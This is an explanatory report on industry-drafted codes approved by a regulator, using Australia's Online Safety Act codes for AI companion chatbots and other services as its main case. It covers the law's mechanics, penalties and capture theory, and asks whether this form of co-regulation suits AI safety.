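# Industry-drafted codes approved by a regulator: how this form of co-regulation works and whether it suits AI safety

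## What does it mean for an industry to write rules and a regulator to approve them?

Co-regulation is rule-making shared between an industry and the state. In the form Australia used for online safety, industry associations draft a code of conduct and a public regulator decides whether it takes legal effect. In September 2025 the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), registered six codes covering AI companion chatbots (programs that talk with users as a friend or romantic partner would), app stores, games, pornography sites and social media. Registration made the codes enforceable, and a company that breaches a direction to comply can face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*.

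Julie Inman Grant, the Commissioner who registered the codes, said they showed that co-regulation can succeed. She added that the public could be confident they represent what the technology industry "itself considers to be proportionate and feasible". Supporters of the method could quote that line because companies know better than anyone what is feasible, and critics could quote it because companies bear the cost of whatever they admit is feasible. Fourteen months later Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which will require online providers to act against foreseeable harms before they occur. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reported possible fines in the billions of dollars.

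Definitions of co-regulation differ in how large a role they give industry. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), in *Regulatory forms*, describes an industry that develops and administers its own arrangements while government provides the legislation to enforce them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), on broadcasting and video platforms, requires only "a legal link between self-regulation and the national legislator" and room for the state to intervene if the scheme misses its objectives. The Australian online safety scheme gives industry a smaller role than the ALRC describes, since industry associations only write the codes and eSafety enforces them. In this narrower sense, co-regulation means that industry drafts a code and a regulator approves or rejects it.

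### From self-regulation to rules written by the state

The ALRC places co-regulation on a continuum of government oversight. Self-regulation is at one end, where an industry writes its own rules and nobody else enforces them. Australia's national advertisers' association set up such a system in 1998, with a code of ethics and a board to hear complaints.

Quasi-regulation, in which government presses companies to act but passes no law, is a little further along. For example, the Australian internet providers Telstra, Optus and Primus agreed to block a list of child-abuse web addresses while the government was proposing to make filtering compulsory. The ALRC concedes that the boundary is blurred and that advertising might belong here too, because governments could well have legislated if advertisers had done nothing.

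The White House's September 2026 AI accord also fits this description. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Officials convened the companies, but no statute requires them to keep these promises.

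Some codes backed by a statute are still formally voluntary. Companies may choose whether to join the codes of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. But interface, a European think tank, points out that these codes can have legal consequences in practice because they operate within a binding due diligence framework. In Australia, an industry draft that a regulator has accepted and entered on a public register is called a registered code, and it is enforceable outright.

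At the far end of the scale, the state writes the rules. Part 3 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to issue codes of practice describing measures that companies can take to meet their legal duties on terrorist content, child abuse material, children's safety and other matters. A company may meet those duties in another way. An Australian provider does not have that freedom under a code that its own trade association wrote. Who writes a rule is therefore separate from how tightly it binds, and a single scale can't show both.

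Ofcom has also published principles for choosing a point on the scale, which date from a 2008 consultation. *Initial assessments of when to adopt self- or co-regulation* (2016) bases the choice on companies' incentives. Self-regulation is most likely to work where the industry collectively wants the problem solved, can set clear objectives, and would reach a solution that meets the public's needs. It is a poor choice where a single company gains by staying out, or by joining and then ignoring the code. Co-regulation can then correct those incentives, and where it cannot, Ofcom turns to statutory regulation. By that reasoning, companion chatbots were a weak candidate for self-regulation, because a provider that profits from long conversations with children has a reason to stay out.

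### How the schemes differ

Much depends on who drafts the code, because the drafter chooses the definitions and the order of priorities, and decides which options to leave out. A reviewer can easily object to a weak measure, but has to know the field well to notice that one is missing. In Australia, according to eSafety, the codes were developed by a steering group of industry associations representing companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

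Consultation is a partial remedy, and its value depends on who hears the responses. The UK Act requires Ofcom to consult twelve listed persons or groups, including representatives of users, children and people who have suffered the harm in question, along with anyone else it considers appropriate, so the regulator hears their views directly. In Australia, the industry associations that drafted the codes ran the public consultation in October and November 2024, so they were the first to weigh objections to their own text, although eSafety also took part in discussions during the process.

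The regulator then needs a test for deciding whether to approve the draft. In Australia, the Commissioner must be satisfied that a code provides "appropriate community safeguards". As worded, this test requires only that the safeguards be sufficient, so a draft can pass even if the Commissioner would have written something stronger. The same draft might fail under a law that required the best technically feasible protection, or protection at least equal to that of an earlier rule.

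Regulators differ in whether they can change a draft they dislike. Some can only accept the draft or send it back to its drafters, a power lawyers call "approve or remand". eSafety cannot edit an industry code, but it can tell the associations what it would refuse to register. The threat of refusal gives it some of the influence that an editing power would, though it uses that influence in private negotiation and not through published amendments. The UK government has a limited power to require changes. A minister may direct Ofcom to modify a draft code for reasons such as national security or public safety, but may not demand that the code recommend a particular measure.

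If nothing follows a rejection, an industry that prefers the existing rules can keep submitting poor drafts. Many schemes therefore include a backstop power, which allows the regulator to write the rules itself if the industry's draft is missing or inadequate. The European directive records that a "legislative backstop" was considered an important factor in getting companies to comply with such codes. In Australia, eSafety may write its own binding rules, called an industry standard, only after the industry process has failed. eSafety explains that Parliament can strike down a standard but has no equivalent power over an industry code. Industry codes therefore face less parliamentary scrutiny than the regulator's own standards, which gives the eSafety Commissioner a reason to accept a mediocre draft.

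Schemes also differ in whether a code binds a whole industry or only the companies that join. A registered Australian code applies to every provider in its part of the industry, including those that had no say in the drafting. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies can decline to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as Meta did in July 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites Meta's refusal in describing how heavily the Act relies on such instruments. Purely voluntary schemes have the same weakness, because they don't bind companies that refuse to sign, and those may be the companies that most need a rule. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, concludes that self-regulation yields "a floor that binds only the signatories".

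Finally, codes differ in the legal protection they give companies that follow them. Under a safe harbour, the law treats a company that follows an approved code as having met the underlying legal duty. Under the UK Act, for example, a provider that takes the measures Ofcom recommends "is to be treated as complying" with the duty they address. This gives companies certainty, but it also makes the regulator's approval more important, because if the code omits a necessary measure, companies can skip it and still comply. Without a safe harbour, a company can cite its adherence to the code as evidence of reasonable conduct, but a court can still find against it.

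### Expertise, speed and capture

Supporters of industry drafting say it brings expertise and speed, while critics say it makes regulatory capture more likely. Expertise, speed and capture each need a definition that someone could check against a record.

Expertise here means technical knowledge that produces measures the regulator could not have specified alone, that are specific enough to carry out, and that work when companies apply them. One can check for this by comparing the industry's draft with the regulator's earlier papers. For example, eSafety published a position paper on the second group of codes in July 2024, before the public consultation on the drafts, so a reader can see what the associations added and dropped.

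Practitioners want practical detail. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, finds that they often regard AI regulation as too abstract or too hard to put into practice. The review also warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the documents and review processes that a rule requires but leaves its practices and risks largely unchanged. A long, detailed code is therefore weak evidence of expertise until someone has checked what companies changed in response to it.

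Speed can mean the time from the regulator's request to the day a rule binds, or the time from a change in technology to a matching change in the rule. By the first measure, eSafety told industry to start on the second group of codes in July 2024 and registered three of them in June 2025 and six in September, roughly eleven and fourteen months later. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* shows a further wait after registration, as the first five codes, on illegal material, entered the register on 16 June 2023 and took effect six months later. In the UK, the Act gave Ofcom 18 months to send its first draft codes to the minister. Ofcom could take up to 12 more months for any of them if it published its reasons. After that came 40 days before Parliament and another 21 days before a code came into force. The British figures are mostly legal limits and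 the Australian ones are actual times, so they do not show which system is faster. They also don't measure how quickly rules follow changes in technology, which matters more for a product that changes every few months.

Capture is the hardest of the three to pin down. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler, whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) credits with formalising the theory, believed that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that scholars and journalists have made the accusation far too cheaply. In their definition, an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly turns the rules away from the public interest and towards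 its own. Anyone who alleges this should do the following:

- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

An industry's benefiting from a rule is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railroad commission, because the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and it could be made useful. They note that the letter, which scholars have quoted for decades as proof of capture, proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

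Industry drafting makes part of this test easy to meet, because the industry's action is on the public record. A critic still has to show intent and a shift from some baseline. For that baseline, Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. For the Australian codes that would be "appropriate community safeguards", a phrase loose enough to fit many drafts. The regulator's position paper offers a firmer baseline, at least for measures that eSafety asked for and the associations left out.

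Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation disappeared or if lawmakers replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. Even weak capture can be reason enough to reject an industry-drafted code, because the alternative is often a standard the regulator writes itself, and a code that is better than no rule may be worse than that standard.

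### Why the question arises for AI

Developers hold most of the technical knowledge needed to write rules on AI. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance go to the dominant technology companies for help, and those companies have a stake in the answer. This does not make all industry evidence suspect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the research that commenters cite to US federal policymakers, places the risk with a small set of organisations that repeatedly introduce their own work, rather than with industry as a whole. Practice also changes within months, so a precaution written into a statute may be out of date before the statute takes effect. Legislatures can avoid that problem by requiring "adequate" or "reasonable" precautions, as failure-to-prevent offences do when they make a company criminally liable for a harm it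 lacked proper procedures to stop. Someone must then decide which tests, safeguards and monitoring are adequate for a given AI system. If no code or regulator has done so beforehand, a court will have to decide after the harm has occurred.

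## How does an industry draft become binding law?

In Australia, an industry draft becomes law under Part 9, Division 7 of the Online Safety Act (sections 132 to 150). The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Online Safety Act 2021* (2021), a compilation from December 2024, contains the wording that applied when eSafety registered the chatbot codes. In section 137, Parliament states that it intends industry associations to write the codes. It also intends the Commissioner to make reasonable efforts to have a code registered for each part of the industry within six months of the Act's commencement, or a standard within twelve. Registration took longer. According to eSafety's register, the first five codes came fourteen months after the first requests, and the first two standards followed a year later.

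The explanatory memorandum to the 2021 bill, on the Federal Register of Legislation, calls the drafts "self-regulatory industry codes", even though the rules can bind a company against its will.

### Asking for a draft

Section 135 divides the online industry into eight groups: social media, "relevant electronic services" (such as messaging, chat and multiplayer games), "designated internet services" (including websites), search engines, app stores, hosting services, internet carriage services, and businesses that make, supply, maintain or install equipment for getting online. Any company in a group is a "participant" in it under section 136, whether or not it belongs to a trade association.

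The Commissioner starts the process by asking an association, in a written notice under section 141, to develop a code on specified matters and submit it by a deadline. The deadline must be at least 120 days away, and the Commissioner may extend it. The notice can also include progress targets, such as a preliminary draft within 60 days. If no association represents a group, the Commissioner may publish a notice under section 141A inviting one to form, allowing at least 60 days.

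In practice eSafety has given associations longer. Its register shows that the first notices, in April 2022, allowed about five months, and that eSafety then extended the deadline from September to November. For the second set of codes, it extended the deadline from December 2024 to the end of February 2025. eSafety also changed which associations would do the drafting at the industry's request, adding Digital Industry Group Inc to the notice for equipment providers and dropping the Interactive Games & Entertainment Association from the one for designated internet services. Division 7 doesn't require an association to have a minimum share of a group as members. The Commissioner only has to be satisfied that the association represents the group.

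An association may write a code without waiting for a notice from the Commissioner, but a notice gives the Commissioner a way to respond if the draft is poor. eSafety describes itself as "required" to ask industry first. Under section 141 it only "may" ask, but the effect is much the same, because if a group has an association and no registered code, section 145 allows a standard only after such a request.

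The associations have wide freedom over what a code covers. Section 138 lists 36 examples of possible matters, from parental consent for children's accounts to complaint handling, and the explanatory memorandum says the list does not limit what a code may contain. Division 7 itself makes only one item compulsory. Under section 139, a code that sets up procedures for complaints about harmful material on social media, messaging services or websites must also cover referring dissatisfied complainants to the Commissioner.

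### The decision to register

Once the association submits its code, section 140 governs what happens. The Commissioner may register it only if satisfied that:

- the association represents that group of companies;
- the code provides "appropriate community safeguards" on any matter it covers that is of "substantial relevance to the community", and handles its other matters "in an appropriate manner";
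- the association published a draft, gave both the public and the group's companies at least 30 days to comment, and considered what they sent;
- the Commissioner had a chance to comment while the code was in development.

The two consultations can run at the same time, as they did in September 2022. The association must consider the responses, but Division 7 does not require it to publish them or explain why it rejected any.

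The safeguards test has a gap, because it applies only "to the extent to which the code deals with" a matter. A code that never mentions a danger does not fail the test on that danger. Section 145 partly fills the gap by allowing the Commissioner to set a standard where the draft lacks appropriate safeguards on a matter "specified in the request". The Commissioner can therefore act on an omission much more easily if the request named the missing subject.

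The Commissioner cannot edit a draft or register only its good parts. If a draft handles nine subjects well and one badly, the Commissioner must either reject the whole document or persuade the association to fix it.

The duty to consult the Commissioner during drafting leaves room for persuasion, as the law firm Bird & Bird's account of the first codes shows. The associations submitted their drafts on 18 November 2022. On 9 February 2023 the Commissioner told them that the drafts did not provide appropriate community safeguards and were unlikely to qualify for registration. The associations submitted eight revised codes on 31 March. The Commissioner eventually registered six and wrote standards to replace the other two.

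The associations had reason to take the February warning seriously because the Commissioner can already set a standard if a draft lacks appropriate safeguards. But they still chose the new wording, and could offer the smallest change they thought the Commissioner would accept.

### When the regulator writes the rules

Section 145 allows the Commissioner to write an industry standard in several situations. After a request for a code, it is enough that the association:

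- fails to deliver a code;
- misses a progress target set in the notice;
- produces a draft that lacks appropriate safeguards on a matter in the request; or
- submits a code that the Commissioner refuses to register.

If the association misses a target, the Commissioner can therefore write a standard before the association has finished its draft. The Commissioner may also write one if no association comes forward after a notice under section 141A, or if a registered code later proves deficient.

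Beyond these grounds, the Commissioner must be satisfied that a standard is "necessary or convenient" to provide appropriate community safeguards or otherwise to regulate the group adequately. The industry's draft is also judged on whether it provides appropriate community safeguards. Section 148 requires the Commissioner to publish a draft standard, allow at least 30 days for comments and have due regard to them. The communications minister may issue directions on how the Commissioner uses the power to make standards, but section 140 contains no similar provision for registering codes.

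A code and a standard can contain the same words and still differ in law:

| | Registered code | Industry standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | An industry association | The Commissioner |
| Who receives the public's comments | The association | The Commissioner |
| Whether Parliament can strike it down | No | Yes |
| When a company first risks a civil penalty | When it disobeys a direction to comply | When it breaches the standard |
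| Which prevails if they conflict | | The standard |

The difference in penalties matters most to a company deciding how much to spend on compliance. Under section 146, a company can face a civil penalty simply for breaching a standard. If it breaches a code, it becomes liable only after the Commissioner finds the breach, directs it to comply, and it fails to do so. A company could therefore ignore a code until eSafety noticed, obey the direction, and owe no civil penalty for the earlier period. An industry that gets its own draft registered gains this extra warning as well as control over the wording.

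### Whom a code binds and how eSafety enforces it

A registered code binds every participant in its group, including companies that enter the market after registration. For a company outside the association, the only formal chance to influence the text is the 30-day industry consultation. Codes can also apply to foreign companies, because most groups consist of anyone providing the service "to end-users in Australia", and section 162 extends the civil penalty rules to conduct outside the country.

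Enforcement often starts with a complaint. Under sections 40 and 41, an Australian resident, a company active in Australia or a government can complain to the Commissioner about a suspected breach. The Commissioner may also investigate without a complaint (section 42), and need not investigate every complaint. In particular, the Commissioner may refuse to investigate if the person could have complained under the code itself (section 43), which leaves the company to deal with the matter first.

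If the investigation finds a breach, the Commissioner may issue a formal warning under section 144 or go straight to a written direction under section 143. In its notes on other parts of the law, the explanatory memorandum describes formal warnings as a "lighter touch mechanism" that might suit a first contravention. A direction requires the company to comply with "the industry code". On that wording, the company risks a penalty if it later breaches any part of the code, not only the clause it originally broke. eSafety must also enter each direction on its public register, where customers and investors can see it.

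A company that disobeys may receive an infringement notice. If it pays the notice, it avoids a penalty case and admits nothing. Otherwise, the Commissioner can ask a federal court for a civil penalty. The *Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014* gives the Commissioner six years from the alleged contravention to apply. The Commissioner does not have to prove that the company intended to disobey or was negligent, although a reasonable mistake about the facts is a defence. The court decides the amount, taking into account the harm, the circumstances and any similar conduct that a court has already found against the company.

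Under sections 156 to 159, the Federal Court can also order a social media, messaging, website or internet access provider to stop providing its service. The provider must have contravened the civil penalty rules in Part 9 at least twice in twelve months, and the service's continued operation must have become a significant community safety risk as a result. Disobeying a direction under a code counts towards the two contraventions, but breaching the code before any direction does not.

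Companies get little explicit legal protection for obeying a code. Section 221 shields them from civil lawsuits over actions they take to comply with removal notices, blocking notices and several other orders from the Commissioner, but it does not list registered codes or directions to follow them.

### How large is the maximum penalty?

In 2025, the maximum penalty for disobeying a direction was A$9.9 million for an individual and A$49.5 million for a company. Section 143 sets the penalty at 30,000 penalty units. The government raises the value of a unit from time to time, and in 2025 it was A$330. Section 82(5) of the Regulatory Powers Act allows a court to order a company to pay up to five times the stated penalty. HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) gives the maximum as A$9.9 million, which applies to individuals, while eSafety gives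 A$49.5 million. eSafety's figure is more useful because nearly all the providers are companies.

It is now out of date. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026) gives a value of A$364 per unit from 1 July 2026, which raises the result of the same calculation:

| Date of contravention | Value of one unit | 30,000 units (individual) | Five times that (company) |
|---|---|---|---|
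| 7 November 2024 to 30 June 2026 | A$330 | A$9.9 million | A$49.5 million |
| From 1 July 2026 | A$364 | A$10.92 million | A$54.6 million |

The A$99 million figure in coverage from 2026 refers to a proposal to double the maximum to 60,000 units for systematic breaches of a different rule, the ban on social media accounts for children under 16 (Pinsent Masons, 2026).

The maximum penalty for ignoring a direction to follow a code does not grow with each day of delay. The Regulatory Powers Act normally treats every day that a company misses a deadline as a separate contravention, but section 143(3) exempts directions under a code. The rule still applies to, for example, a notice to remove certain pornographic material. The basic penalty there is 500 units, which for a company comes to A$910,000 a day at the current rate. After 60 days, the maximum for ignoring one such notice would equal the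 maximum for ignoring a direction to follow a code.

The Regulatory Powers Act caps an infringement notice for a single contravention by a company at 60 penalty units, or A$21,840, about 1/2,500 of the A$54.6 million a court could order. A large platform would hardly notice the smaller penalty, so the credibility of the larger one depends on eSafety's willingness to go to court.

### Changing a code and challenging a decision

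Under section 142, a registered code can be changed only by replacing it, not by amending it. The association must write the new code and take it through section 140 again, though it can skip the consultations if the changes are minor. When the Commissioner registers the new code, the old one comes off the register. This protects companies from sudden changes in the rules, but it makes a code slow to update when the technology changes.

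Section 230 offers a way round the delay by allowing a code to incorporate another document "as in force or existing from time to time", even one that nobody has written yet. The document can be an international technical standard or something a person or organisation wrote unilaterally. A code could, for instance, require companies to follow the latest version of an outside body's testing method. That would keep the code current, but it would also let the outside body change companies' obligations without a new decision by the Commissioner.

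Division 7 does not let the Commissioner simply cancel a code that is working badly. The code must first have been on the register for at least 180 days. The Commissioner must then be satisfied that it is deficient, meaning that it is not "operating to provide" appropriate safeguards or otherwise fails to regulate the group adequately, and must give the association a set period to fix it. If the association does not, the Commissioner may write a standard, which overrides the code wherever the two conflict. This test depends more on what the code achieves in practice, and less on what it promises, than the decision to register does. Parliament can also end codes by repealing the law behind them, as the Department of Infrastructure's draft bill of September 2026 proposed.

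Rights to challenge the Commissioner's decisions are uneven. Under section 220, an association whose code the Commissioner refuses can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider the merits of the decision. A company directed to comply can do the same. The Commissioner must also run an internal review scheme for these decisions. But section 220 gives nobody a right to have the tribunal review a decision to register a code. A small company that thinks the code unworkable, or a children's charity that thinks it too weak, would have to seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether the Commissioner acted lawfully, not whether the safeguards were good enough.

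## Why should separating drafting from approval produce better rules, and when should it fail?

Much of the case for having industry draft rules and a regulator approve them comes from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, who wanted a better way to control corporate crime. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) starts with the shortage of government inspectors. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, he found that headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week at a time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

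Companies were better able to police themselves, but not necessarily more willing. Braithwaite thought that a voluntary programme would stop violations that cost the company money and some that cost it nothing, while managers would usually ignore advice that was expensive to follow. He therefore proposed "enforced self-regulation", which would work as follows:

1. The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
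2. A public agency approves the rules, or sends them back if they are too weak, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment.
3. The company sets up an independent internal group to enforce the rules.
4. If management overrules that group, its director must tell the agency, and commits a crime by staying silent.
5. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, even though the company wrote them.

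The agency could not approve rules that fell below the legislature's minimum standards. A later chapter in *Regulatory Theory* credits the article with recognising what businesses can contribute while keeping the state central to setting, monitoring and enforcing norms.

Braithwaite expected the rules to be more precise than ordinary regulation. Many countries require company accounts to be "true and fair", and a defendant can easily find an eminent accountant to say that its accounts are. If the company has written detailed accounting rules for itself, a prosecutor only has to show that it broke them. He also expected rules to change faster, because an agency could let one company try a new method without setting a precedent for the rest. He thought companies would take more responsibility for rules they had written themselves. One drug company executive had told him that if the firm fudged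 a research result, it was the health department's job to find out.

In American coal mines, operators wrote their own plans for supporting the roof, and the federal mine safety agency approved them. Officials told Braithwaite that most approvals took a couple of working days, although an innovative plan could take up to thirty. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. So an agency can approve private rules quickly, and courts can punish people who break them. But Braithwaite did not compare injury rates under company-written and government-written rules, so we can't tell from this example whether the plans made mines safer.

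The proposal also differs from the Australian codes in giving each company its own rules, and several of Braithwaite's arguments depend on this. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) distinguishes the proposal from "coregulation", in which an industry association regulates its members and government oversees or ratifies the arrangement. A single code covering every messaging service in Australia cannot fit each company closely, and the companies have to agree among themselves before it can change. The association still contributes its members' technical knowledge and may secure their commitment, but a company outside the association has little reason to treat the code as its own.

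### The risk of capture

Braithwaite recognised that companies would slip provisions into their rules without the agency noticing their full effect, because company lawyers would spend more time on the text than any official. He wrote that there could be "no satisfactory answer" to this objection, except that companies find ways round every system of control. Companies also influenced rules that governments wrote. A former president of the American drug manufacturers' association recalled commenting on 60 proposed regulations over three or four years. At least a third never appeared in final form, and he said that every one included a significant part of the association's suggestions.

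Stigler's theory of capture offers a more pessimistic explanation for this kind of influence. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries seek regulation because the state can do things they cannot do for themselves, such as pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. He expected an industry to prefer barriers to entry over cash, because any subsidy would attract new firms and have to be shared with them. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. In his account, voters rarely stop such arrangements because voting on each issue separately would be far too expensive, so they have to leave decisions to representatives with wide discretion.

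Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where longer rail journeys meant that trucks competed less with trains, and where a larger share of highways had a high-quality surface. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The effects of farmers' and railways' interests fit his theory well, but the effect of road quality fits a public-interest explanation at least as well, since heavy trucks damage poor roads.

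Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, although scholars now identify it with the idea. According to an essay in ProMarket, he overclaimed when he wrote that industry acquires regulation "as a rule". Stigler also described limits on what industries can get. Under the American oil import scheme of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market.

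That protection could be weaker when an association drafts the rules and its largest members pay for the work. A regulator that checks only whether a draft is too weak might then approve a strict one that favors those members, because it requires what they already do and what their smaller rivals cannot afford.

### Approval as a bargain

How far an industry can shape a code in its own favor depends on what happens if the regulator rejects it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this for local public spending, such as American school budgets. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law, which may be zero. The superintendent wants the largest budget that will pass, and the worse the fallback is for voters,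 the larger that budget can be. Voters who would have preferred a moderate budget will approve a large one if the alternative is no money for schools.

An association drafting a code is in a similar position to the superintendent, although it usually wants a less demanding rule rather than a bigger budget. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 100, the regulator wants 80 and industry wants 30. The regulator loses one point for every point by which the rule misses 80, and it also counts the effort and delay of writing its own rule as a loss. It accepts a draft if it would lose at least as much by refusing. Industry knows this and offers the acceptable draft closest to 30.

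| What follows a refusal | Regulator's loss from refusing | What industry offers |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator writes a rule at 80, at a cost of 5 | 5 | 75 |
| The regulator writes a rule at 80, at a cost of 20 | 20 | 60 |
| As above, with a one-in-four chance that Parliament strikes the rule down and leaves none | 40 | 40 |
| An existing rule at 50 stays, and the regulator cannot write its own | 30 | 50 |
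| There is no rule | 80 | 30 |

If the regulator would lose 20 points by writing its own rule, for example, a draft at 60 leaves it as well off as refusing, so it accepts. If refusal means no rule, the regulator would accept almost anything, and industry offers what it wants. A one-in-four chance that Parliament strikes down the regulator's rule, with a loss of 80 points, adds 20 points to the regulator's expected loss. In Australia, eSafety runs this risk only when it writes a standard.

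A later change in Oregon tested how much the fallback matters. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget often faced a fallback of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. By the same logic, an old code should stay in force until a better one replaces it, because if it expired, the regulator would have to bargain under the threat of having no rule.

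Legislatures can also strengthen the regulator's position by setting a minimum. The American mine safety law that Braithwaite described allowed a mine to use its own method only if it protected miners at least as well as the official standard. In the example, a statutory minimum of 70 would rule out a draft at 60 even if the regulator would accept it. Australia's test of "appropriate community safeguards" leaves more to the regulator's judgement, so the regulator may be more tempted to settle.

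Ayres and Braithwaite suggested another approach, a "penalty" default that companies would dislike enough to propose rules of their own. This works best when the regulator would be content to let the default take effect. In the example, an automatic rule at 80 would leave industry no room to bargain. If the automatic rule were 95, the regulator would think it 15 points too strict, and industry could get approval for a draft at 65, which is 15 points too lenient.

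The model covers a single decision, but regulators deal with the same associations for years. A regulator that accepts 60 to save itself trouble shows industry what to offer next time. One that refuses a draft and writes its own rule, as eSafety did twice with the first codes, may have more work at the time but receive better offers later. A regulator that can only send a draft back, like the one that oversees the reliability of the US electricity grid, has to use delay and persuasion instead.

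### When the regulator cannot judge the draft

We have assumed so far that the regulator knows how strict each draft is. In practice, the drafters often know much more than the regulator about what a measure will achieve, which is the main reason for involving them. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, showed why it can make sense to let experts make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They were trying to explain why the US House of Representatives often gives up its right to amend bills from its own committees.

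In their model, a committee first decides whether to do the work of finding out what different policies would do. The House can see whether the committee has done this work, but not what it learned. If the House can amend the bill freely, it will use anything it learns from the bill to move the policy towards its own preference. The committee therefore writes bills that reveal little, or does not investigate. If the House can only accept or reject the bill, the committee has more influence over the result and more reason to do the work. The House gets a policy that leans towards the committee's preference but rests on better information.

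The House gains from this exchange unless its preferences are extremely far from the committee's or expertise is prohibitively expensive. An association likewise has more reason to pay for engineers and testing if it knows the regulator cannot take the results and rewrite the draft. This is an argument for not giving eSafety the power to edit codes. But an association, unlike a committee made up of House members, answers to companies that may profit from a weak rule.

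Companies' preferences are closer to the regulator's in some industries than in others. Braithwaite found that drug companies encouraged their quality inspectors to be uncompromising, because defective products led to lawsuits and unhappy customers. When other people bear most of the harm, a company is less likely to use its expertise to write a draft that the regulator would want.

Approval also works less well when the regulator cannot judge the drafts accurately. On the illustrative scale, suppose that half of the drafts that appear to achieve 60 really do, while the others achieve only 40, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. It then expects to lose 30 points on average by approving one. If it would lose 35 points by writing its own rule, it approves them all, and half the codes are weak. If it would lose only 25, it refuses them all, including the sound ones.

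Ignorance also weakens the regulator's backstop power. If a rule the regulator wrote itself would achieve only 60 points in practice, and the effort of writing it took away 20, refusing a draft would leave the regulator with 40. An industry that knew this could offer a draft worth only 40. Having technical staff therefore improves the drafts a regulator receives, even if it never writes a rule itself.

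Approval can fail when officials don't scrutinize a private rule closely enough, and Braithwaite gave an example from aviation. Airlines wrote operating procedures for each new route, and aviation authorities ratified them. In 1979 an Air New Zealand flight with 257 people on board crashed in Antarctica, and the inquiry examined breaches of the approved rules on minimum safe altitudes. Braithwaite partly blamed regulators for not giving such an unusual route the painstaking scrutiny it needed.

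### Adding a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite worried that the conditions for good cooperation between a regulator and a company are also the conditions for capture. They borrowed an example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a plant emits sulphur and a regulator decides how strictly to enforce the rules:

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
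| Plant cooperates | 100 tons removed; plant pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; plant pays $4 million |
| Plant evades | 50 tons removed; plant pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; plant pays $3 million |

The regulator and the company both do better by cooperating than by distrusting each other, but each can gain in the short term by taking advantage of the other. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, they can sustain cooperation by retaliating against bad behaviour and then forgiving it. A long relationship also gives the company time to win the regulator over, until the regulator stops responding when the company cheats.

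Not all influence of this kind is harmful. If lobbying persuades the regulator to stop making excessive demands of a plant that is already cooperating, both the plant and the public can gain. Ayres and Braithwaite called this "efficient" capture. Capture is harmful when the regulator stays friendly towards a company that is evading the rules.

Their remedy was "tripartism", which gives a public interest group a formal role alongside the regulator and the company. The group would see all the regulator's information, take part in the negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. With three such groups, the company would have to win over all three as well as the regulator. Rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, would be ready to replace representatives who sold out. By comparison, the public's only formal role in drafting an Australian code is to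 send comments to the industry associations.

A third party can also change what industry must offer to win approval. On the illustrative scale, suppose the regulator loses 20 points if it refuses a draft. Suppose also that a children's charity would challenge any approved code below 80, and that the regulator would lose another 10 points from the challenge. The regulator would now lose 30 points by approving a draft at 60, so industry would have to offer 70 to make approval no worse than refusal. The benefit would shrink if companies could inflict similar losses by challenging the regulator's own rules.

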